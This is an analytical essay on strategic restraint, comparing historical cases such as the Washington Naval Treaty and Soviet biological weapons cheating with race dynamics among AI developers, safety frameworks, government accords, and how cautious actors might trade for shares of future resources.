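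Critics blame the Washington Naval Treaty for leaving American bases in the Philippines and Guam exposed. Its defenders answer that Congress did not want to pay for stronger bases, or even for all the ships the treaty allowed. An unlimited naval race might have favoured the United States, because its economy was much larger than Japan's. Japan's chief delegate, Tomosaburo Kato, supported the treaty partly for this reason. Restraint may have helped Japan more than the United States, which Japan later attacked, but it saved both countries a great deal of money and spared them a decade of rivalry.

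### The biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered them unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 but included no system of inspection.

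The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

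The cheating lasted almost two decades and employed tens of thousands of people. It gave the Soviet Union factories that could make anthrax by the ton, and research into germs that resisted antibiotics. It brought no obvious political gain, because the Soviet Union could not deter or threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and using them against the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation. In their detailed 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that its ambitious genetic research had produced few usable weapons.

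The Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught quickly when it cheated, but it gained so little from cheating that its rival lost almost nothing. A secret AI project could be very different if success brought a decisive strategic advantage.

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, but without inspections the Soviet Union had little reason to believe it. Ken Alibek, who was a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat before he moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed for years that the Americans were cheating too.

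### What separates the losses from the successes

| Case | What the state gave up | What still protected it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori | All killing | Distance, until European ships arrived | Massacre, slavery and loss of land |
| Britain and France | Early action against Germany | Armies, and the sea for Britain | France fell; Britain survived and won with allies |
| Ukraine | Inherited nuclear weapons | Written assurances and a weak army | Lost Crimea, then faced invasion |
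| Tokugawa Japan | Most foreign contact and the pursuit of better guns | Distance and unity at home | Long peace, then unequal treaties and rapid change |
| Switzerland | Alliances and expansion | A large army and mountains | Independence since 1815 |
| Costa Rica | Its army | Regional treaties and American support | Independence since 1948 |
| United States after 1945 | Some freedom to use its power | Overwhelming strength | Lasting alliances |
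| Washington treaty | Larger battle fleets | Fleets strong in home waters | About fourteen years of limits |
| Biological weapons | An American weapons programme | Nuclear weapons | Soviet cheating with little gain |

Limiting its aims seems much less dangerous for a state than neglecting its defence. Switzerland wanted no territory and armed itself heavily. The United States accepted some limits and remained stronger than any other state. The Moriori and Ukraine gave up or neglected means of defence that might have deterred an attack. Still, a state with limited aims and an army can lose, as Belgium and Norway did, and Costa Rica has done well without an army.

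Distance protected the Moriori and Japan only until ships brought expansionist rivals to their shores, and Czechoslovakia lost its protection when its allies withdrew their support. A cautious actor that relies on distance or allies needs to know what would end that protection and to have time to rearm if it ends.

Agreements were easier to keep when rivals could check compliance. Because battleships were visible, Japan openly withdrew from the naval treaty before building beyond its limits. The Soviet Union could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and ignore it because other states could not see its germ laboratories. But verification did not make Japan want to stay in the treaty, and a lack of verification did little harm while the forbidden weapon offered few advantages.

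These comparisons are weak evidence for a general rule. People remember the Moriori because they suffered a catastrophe and Switzerland because it escaped one, so the proportion of successes in the table does not measure a typical restrained state's chances. Several causes also changed together in every case. Unrestrained states were ruined too. Paraguay attacked Brazil in 1864, and by 1870 it had lost the war and most of its men. A fair test would start from a list such as Griffiths and Butcher's, record each state's aims and defences before any attack, and compare restrained states with aggressive ones in equally dangerous places.

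Even that test would leave out the kind of restraint most central to this debate, which is putting off a decision until one has learned what to value. None of these leaders was doing that. The Moriori elders already knew what their gods required, the Tokugawa wanted to stay in power, and Nixon gave up a weapon he did not think he needed. Their histories show the danger of renouncing force or missing a chance to use it, but not that a well-defended country would lose ground merely because it was unsure what to use its power for.

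## Restraint among AI developers and governments

The race to build advanced AI tests the selection argument faster than the history of states does, because developers can overtake one another within months. It mainly tests one kind of caution, giving up speed or sales to reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. So far, no leading developer has had to choose between keeping pace with its rivals and staying open-minded about values.

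### Why careful people joined the race

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that he thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, a year earlier. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the forefront.

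The selection argument applied to companies is that careful people who refuse to build AI do not stop it from being built, and they leave the work to people who worry less. A careful developer can also study the most capable systems, set an example for other companies and advise governments with more authority than an outsider.

Critics reply that each careful developer is one more competitor. OpenAI was founded partly out of worry about Google, Anthropic grew out of disagreements at OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. But it also cites a 2020 survey by Baum and colleagues, who found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.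 With so many projects, the race would probably have continued without the careful developers, although few of the 72 could have afforded to train a leading model.

Suppose that without a careful developer the chance of disaster is 30%. If one joins the race, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a 15% risk. Joining then lowers the total risk only if the risk from its rivals' systems stays below 40%. A new entrant can make rivals speed up, though founders tend to assume that rivals were already going as fast as they could. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a chatbot of their own.

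### A model of developers who trade safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of a race between AI developers, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Developers value their own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity".

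Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the follower's enmity towards the leader. The follower will overtake if es is greater than Δ, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

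Enmity is closely related to certainty about values. A value-confident developer that considers every rival's future worthless has an enmity of 1, while the cautious actor in the earlier bargaining example, which valued its rival's victory at 0.5, has an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give all developers the same enmity, but in their model the follower's choice limits how safe the leader can be. A tolerant leader with a hostile follower close behind therefore has to give up as much safety as a hostile leader would.

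More developers usually mean a smaller gap between the first and the second. If capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full safety costs as much speed as the best developer has) | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 (full safety costs a quarter of that) | 1 | 23% | 45% |
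| 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

This supports the critics, and another result from the model supports them more strongly. Suppose a tolerant leader is 0.2 ahead of a single hostile rival. If the leader wins, there is only a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If it withdraws, the rival no longer needs to hurry and can take every precaution, an outcome the leader values at 0.5, so the leader should withdraw. But this assumes that a developer with no competitors would be perfectly careful. People who founded careful laboratories deny this, because they think some developers never believed in the danger and would cut corners even without competitors.

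One way to lower enmity is to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. Such a promise helps with rivals who want money, but not with those who want to decide what the future is for.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger rises when developers know more about one another's capabilities, since a developer that discovers it is close behind has more reason to cut corners. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing the same risk of disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because developers in the earlier model choose once and cannot respond to one another, whereas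 firms that choose repeatedly can slow down together if each can see what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out. Developers who disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about whether racing is worthwhile.

People seem to behave roughly as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the results. Participants did not risk a real catastrophe, so the experiment is better evidence about how competition changes choices than about how often companies would choose unsafe development.

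### Developers who held back

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to a full-size model by about six months, during which it found no strong evidence of misuse. Despite the delay, OpenAI led the field the following year with GPT-3.

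Anthropic lost more through its early restraint. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. The delay did not prevent the rush that Anthropic had hoped to avoid, because ChatGPT started it instead. By the time Claude went on sale in March 2023, OpenAI had an enormous lead in users.

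In both cases the developer held back a product and continued its research. Staged release has since become common for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

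Stopping research has proved much harder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter called for a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed, launched xAI that July. Because nobody paused alone, the episode does not show how far a developer would have fallen behind by doing so. It suggests that a public appeal with no means of enforcement is too weak to start a joint pause.

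### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies would copy one another's precautions, and to some extent it did. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Anthropic (2026), some companies also introduced filters like its own against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish similar frameworks. Imitation spread caution in this case, although Schmookler expected it to spread the ways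 of power.

However, the safeguards that spread were fairly cheap. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons and found that it could do so alone at reasonable cost. It expected later levels of protection to be harder to achieve this way. It cites, as an example, a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

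### Why Anthropic changed its promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. The current version (2026) gives the selection argument almost word for word. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

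An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also eased its restrictions because it had found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

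The policy still contains promises to delay, but whether they apply depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race in which nobody knows how careful the others are, which is the most likely situation and, in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the most dangerous.

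A conditional promise has an advantage over an unconditional one because it gives rivals a reason to take precautions. If a rival takes them, Anthropic will do the same, whereas a rival gains nothing by matching a company that will be careful anyway. This works only if each company can see the other's precautions, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. Outsiders will find that even harder to judge. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, but this gives rivals little to rely on.

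### The dispute with the Pentagon

That same February, Anthropic showed a different kind of restraint when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it included similar limits, though critics doubted they were as strong. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

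A competitor stepped in at once, as the selection argument predicts. But the competitor felt it had to claim similar principles, and Anthropic stayed in the race. In December its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among publicly available models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Turning down a customer loses a company money and goodwill but does not directly stop its research. The episode also shows that a government can punish restraint, a danger that models of races between companies usually omit.

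### How much of a lead there is to give up

The leading companies keep their best models on their own computers, but others publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka measured how far an open-weight model trailed closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its developers released it a month earlier, and the gap had grown because no better open-weight model had appeared since.

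Estimates vary with the skill measured:

| Measure | Gap between the best closed and open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka, December 2026) | About 3 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla, September 2026) | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |

The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

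These gaps indicate roughly how long all the closed developers could pause together before the best downloadable models caught up. A developer that paused alone would have far less time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Any one of the three companies would have risked its position by spending even a month on extra safety work, but together they might have had three to six months.

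The true figures could be larger because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything. Followers learn from leaders' published methods and their models' answers, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped, and a joint pause could then last longer than the present gap suggests. But Aschenbrenner's plan to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety assumes a lead that no company has shown in public.

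### Two rivals that withheld the same discovery

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Both had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks based on such weaknesses, and moving their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

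This is real restraint by close rivals, but the circumstances made it unusually easy. Neither company would have gained much commercially by publishing a way to break the internet's security, and both would have risked blame for the damage. Each could also coordinate through a government. The companies did not agree to stop looking for weaknesses. They argue that finding them early gives defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

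The secret may not last long. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, somebody outside the two companies could have a comparable model by mid-2027, around when the companies plan to finish protecting themselves. It could take longer, because the models that made the discoveries are ahead of those on sale. Many other organisations will probably need more time to switch. As with GPT-2, withholding gives people time to prepare, and how much it helps depends on how they use that time.

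### What governments were prepared to accept

The American government favoured speed with voluntary precautions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could matter a great deal, since a law would bind companies even when their rivals were tempted to cheat, but it would not cover developers in other countries.

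In November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which he hoped the G20 would adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

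The guardrail on human control could slow AI development, although none of the guardrails explicitly limits its pace. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Developers might therefore have to stop if they were required to prove they could control a system before building it, but the Compact would change very little if they only had to promise to try. The institute planned to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami, and those standards will matter more than the guardrail's general principle.

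China has presented itself as a supporter of international rules and wants a large role in writing them. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 alongside Britain and the United States, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China's support for such an institution does not commit it to slowing down, and its developers make the strongest open-weight models. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, names China's ambitions, American reservations and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to Burnham's plan. Without China, an agreement would leave the leading open-weight developers free to catch up with the most advanced companies, and it would not cover those companies unless the United States joined.

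### Which restraint has survived competition

Developers have shown restraint when it barely set back their research. They have delayed releases, filtered dangerous answers, refused particular uses and withheld a dangerous discovery. Anthropic, which has emphasised its caution more than most, was among the leaders at the end of 2026, so competition has not eliminated careful companies. But no leading developer has stopped research for long while its rivals continued, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so before the promise was tested. So far competition has changed what careful companies will promise more than which companies lead. This looks like what happens to Schmookler's tribe that survives by becoming more like its neighbours, although Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon suggests that the resemblance has limits.

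The best test of unilateral restraint would be for a developer to delay a finished, profitable model for several months while a rival was equally advanced. Researchers could then measure how many customers and employees the developer lost, how its next model compared with its rivals', and whether the rivals used the time to take precautions or to get ahead. If the developer recovered within a year, the argument for abandoning unilateral promises would look much weaker. Anthropic would provide a different test if it gained a clear lead, because its policy would then require it to delay unless it could show that catastrophic risk was contained.

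Joint restraint depends on whether companies will accept a limit that slows them down. If the White House gives its accord legal force, the first sign that they will would be an audit that delays a major model. Burnham's Compact would be a harder test if it required developers to prove that they can control their models and let foreign inspectors check the proof. A short trial pause by the leading American companies could show how much open-weight developers depend on them. If progress in China also slowed, the Americans would have more time for safety work than their current lead implies. Otherwise, a longer pause would have to include China.

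## What is lost if cautious actors keep only a share

A cautious group that falls behind a faster-growing rival might still keep a tenth of all resources. Some people could get nearly everything they want from a tenth of the reachable universe, while others would count having only a tenth as a 90% loss.

### How much good a small share can do

A total utilitarian judges a future by the total amount of happiness in it. Ten galaxies can support ten times as many happy lives as one, so a 10% share brings 10% of the good.

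Most of what people want for themselves is easier to satisfy. Good health, close friends and a beautiful place to live don't require a galaxy. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* suggests that a logarithmic scale is often a better measure of the value of large quantities of resources than a linear one. On that scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose settling space multiplies humanity's resources by 10^20, and a group values every tenfold increase equally. If the group owned everything, it would get all 20 increases. With a tenth, it would get 19, or 95% of the value, and with a hundredth it would get 18, or 90%.

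*No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse at Forethought, calls moral views "easygoing" if they count a wide range of futures as close to the best possible, and "fussy" if they do not. It finds that most plausible views seem to be fussy, partly because a future's value may be the product of many factors. In that case, a future that scored 90% on each of ten factors would be worth only 35% of the best one. A rich and peaceful society could lose most of the available value through a single serious mistake, such as creating digital minds that suffer. It might correct that mistake through more reflection, but not by acquiring more galaxies.

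A cautious actor cannot know which kind of values it will end up with. In a companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect great wealth to make people care more about wants that grow with resources, because their other wants will already be satisfied. These wants need not be generous, since someone might want to collect galaxies or have more monuments than a rival. Billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year.

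### What a minority could buy

Two groups that want different things can sometimes both get most of what they want. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that both sides think make the world better or help them meet their moral obligations. For example, someone who hates litter could agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops littering.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to space. They imagine that most people want a familiar kind of utopia, which would fit in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants to fill as many galaxies as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest, both get nearly the best future they can imagine.

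A small minority could gain a great deal from such a trade. Suppose the majority owns 99% of every galaxy and the utilitarians own 1%. The majority values the whole Milky Way at 99 points and all the other galaxies together at 1 point. The utilitarians offer their 1% of the Milky Way for half of the majority's holdings elsewhere. By its own valuation, the majority would gain 0.99 points and give up about 0.5, while the utilitarians' share of the universe would rise from 1% to about 50%.

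The trade works because the majority hardly cares about distant galaxies. If it valued all of them together as much as the Milky Way, the utilitarians could trade their 1% of the Milky Way for at most another 1% of the distant galaxies. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have even less to trade, unless they can use the same resources for both aims. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might together create beings who are both blissful and wise. But two groups that worship different gods may find no such compromise, even though their values look more alike.

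People who mainly want to prevent suffering could also benefit, as Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). If most people were indifferent to digital minds, a minority that cared about them might secure better treatment for them by giving up little in return.

Because a cautious actor is patient, it can trade before it knows what it wants. It could give up resources now to people who want them soon, in return for a larger share later. But it should avoid permanently trading away anything it might come to value.

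### What could prevent the trade

If only a few people hold power, the minority may have nothing to offer. A majority could also ban what the minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban, even though a hedonist might consider them among the best goods money can buy.

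Timing also matters. People who still lack comfort and security might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, but once they are enormously rich, they may want galaxies themselves. The best time for cautious actors to buy may therefore come before they know what they would do with the galaxies. They could still buy early and decide later, provided somebody will enforce the contract.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are especially worried about threats. Suppose one group cares deeply about animals and another doesn't. The second group can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of animals unless the first hands over resources. The first group then either loses the resources or risks the animals suffering, and is worse off than if the second group had never existed. Even in ordinary trade, a group known to exchange resources for the good treatment of digital minds can give others a reason to start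 treating them badly.

A few threats could do great damage if suffering matters more than happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bads such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods. At ten times, groups that used 9% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel all the good everyone else could do with the other 91%. At four times, they would need 20%.

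People with good values may also refuse to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice, but doubt that every group would accept and obey a legal ban. They have not studied the problem closely, and other researchers publish little about it because spreading the idea could make threats more common.

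### Fanatics with 1% of the universe

Diminishing returns do not protect a cautious actor from loss if it also cares about what happens outside its share. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) warns that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the reachable universe (ten million galaxies, if it contains a billion) could still cause astronomical suffering.

Althaus and his co-authors fear that some fanatics would use AI to punish their enemies forever. To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted only those who agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1%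 of humanity deserved it. That left 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. The questions were abstract, many people answered inconsistently, and the online samples did not represent whole countries. Most religious believers would consider it blasphemous for humans to build a hell. But even a much lower true figure would not be very reassuring, because a single ruler with enough power might be able to build one without popular support.

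Trade may not help much with such a ruler. Fanatics often treat compromise as betrayal, and people they regard as evil have little reason to trust their promises. Althaus and his co-authors still warn against trying to remove all fanatics from power whatever the consequences, because that could itself start a war.

Whether 1% is enough to ruin the future depends on how much suffering counts relative to good. If it counts ten times as much, fanatics who devoted 1% of all resources to causing suffering would cancel about a tenth of the good that everyone else could do. They would cancel all of it only if suffering counted 99 times as much. By MacAskill's weights, the future could therefore contain vast suffering and still be good overall, but people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject those weights.

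### What the winners of a long contest might value

The other 99% could belong to whoever competes best. In an interview for Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith considers what would be left if selection favoured power-maximising values for a very long time. He points out that the winners could not be mindless, because they would have to build excellent spaceships. They would also need a deep understanding of the universe, and would probably cooperate when it was useful. They might be conscious too, if consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world.

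Carlsmith finds limited comfort in this. Cooperation that lasts only while it is useful gives nobody a reason to be kind to those too weak to help or retaliate. Strong selection for power could also strip away play and leisure, as in Bostrom's scenario of edited minds, and leave a universe full of impressive machines but with little joy.

Carlsmith uses a story about three fish to argue that people need not trust competition to continue just because it produced humans. A small fish creates a middle-sized one, which can now create a big one. The middle-sized fish has reason to be glad that the process went this far and to stop it there, because the big fish would eat it.

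He also doubts that discovering moral truths, even if such truths exist, would be enough to make the winners good. Correct mathematics usually makes people more powerful, but if being wrong about one branch of it brought an advantage, strong enough selection would produce minds that were brilliant in general and wrong about that branch. Selection could likewise produce minds that knew what was right and had little desire to do it.

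The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argued that harsh competition does not usually leave only one perfect competitor. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many kinds survive. When one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success.

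Millidge thinks human values came from the same sort of competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who fought alone, so humans evolved affection for allies and anger at cheaters. He thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons, under conditions that include roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between parties who remember one another.

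Repeated dealings can give two parties a reason to cooperate, as a standard example shows. Suppose each gains 3 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they fight. If one betrays the other, it gains 5 that round, but they fight in every round afterwards. Each then does at least as well by cooperating as by betraying if the chance of another round is at least 50%. This reason to cooperate disappears if one party can destroy the other, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

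Millidge admits that AI systems might not meet his conditions. One system could become far stronger than the rest, or the systems could merge instead of trading. They might also be clever enough to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and so not need rules such as "do not steal".

Commenters on the talk also objected that recognisable values need not be good ones. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but one commenter said a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how humans treat other animals. Cooperation among humans has mostly excluded chickens, and cooperation among AI systems could exclude humans in the same way.

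In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that our sufficiently evolved descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans pursue that goal through a muddle of desires and habits, but a mind that understood the goal directly could adapt better to new environments. Selection would continue even under a world government, favouring those who gained the government's permission to reproduce.

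Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, but he would not try to prevent it. He objects that prevention, like the long reflection, would take a world government. He adds that civilisation might slowly rot under such an arrangement, which would last only until civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving. He allows that maximising reproduction might sometimes serve other values, but doubts that this would last.

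### How much risk is worth taking to stay ahead

Suppose a cautious actor faces a 30% risk of falling to a 10% share. It could remove that risk by doing something that might destroy everything, such as starting a war. Let the future it would build after reflection be worth 1, the future in which it has only a 10% share be worth v, and total ruin be worth 0. Then it should accept up to a 0.3(1 − v) chance of ruin to remove the risk.

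| What the rival does with the other 90% | Acceptable chance of ruin if value grows with resources | The same, if a tenth brings 95% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 27% | 1.5% |
| A third of the good that the cautious actor would do with it | 18% | At most 1.5% |
| Uses 1% of all resources to cause suffering that counts ten times as much as good, and does nothing of value with the rest | 30% | 4.5% |
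| The same, but suffering counts a hundred times as much | 57% | 31.5% |

An actor with easily satisfied values has little reason to fight for a larger share, unless it expects its rival to cause suffering and gives that suffering very great weight. If Millidge's hopes are right, an actor that always gains value from more resources should accept less risk of ruin to get a larger share. If the rival would do as much good as the cautious actor, no risk of ruin is worth accepting. Hanson comes closest to this view.

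The table assumes that the rival lets the cautious actor keep its 10%. If the rival took that share too and did nothing of value with it, both figures in the first row would rise to 30%. Strong defences and enforceable property rights are therefore worth most to people with easily satisfied values, for whom these protections could make falling behind almost harmless.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that individuals should respond by seeking power. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a person could usually do more by helping humanity survive or make better decisions. This argument is weaker for a large state or coalition, which could gain a substantial share of the future.

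### Disagreements that facts cannot settle

Researchers could test part of Millidge's case by letting AI agents compete in simulations where some are much stronger and all can copy themselves or merge. The test would be whether the strong agents keep cooperating with the weak ones when cooperation no longer benefits the strong ones. Better theories of consciousness might show whether such agents have experiences.

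Such results would not resolve disagreements over values like the one between Hanson and defenders of the long reflection. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases several conversations, the AI researcher Katja Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replies that values have changed a great deal throughout history and we should expect them to keep changing. Even an accurate prediction of those later values would not settle whether Grace ought to accept them.

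A single actor that is unsure of its own values faces a similar problem. By keeping only a tenth of all resources, it loses 90% of the value if its values grow in proportion to resources, and 5% if they are easily satisfied. If it thinks each equally likely, the average loss is 47.5%, but only if the best future is worth the same on both views. A total utilitarian might say that billions of galaxies full of happy people are worth billions of times more than one such galaxy. Nobody can measure which scale is correct, but on the utilitarian's scale the average loss would depend almost entirely on the utilitarian view, even if the actor gave that view only a small chance of being right.

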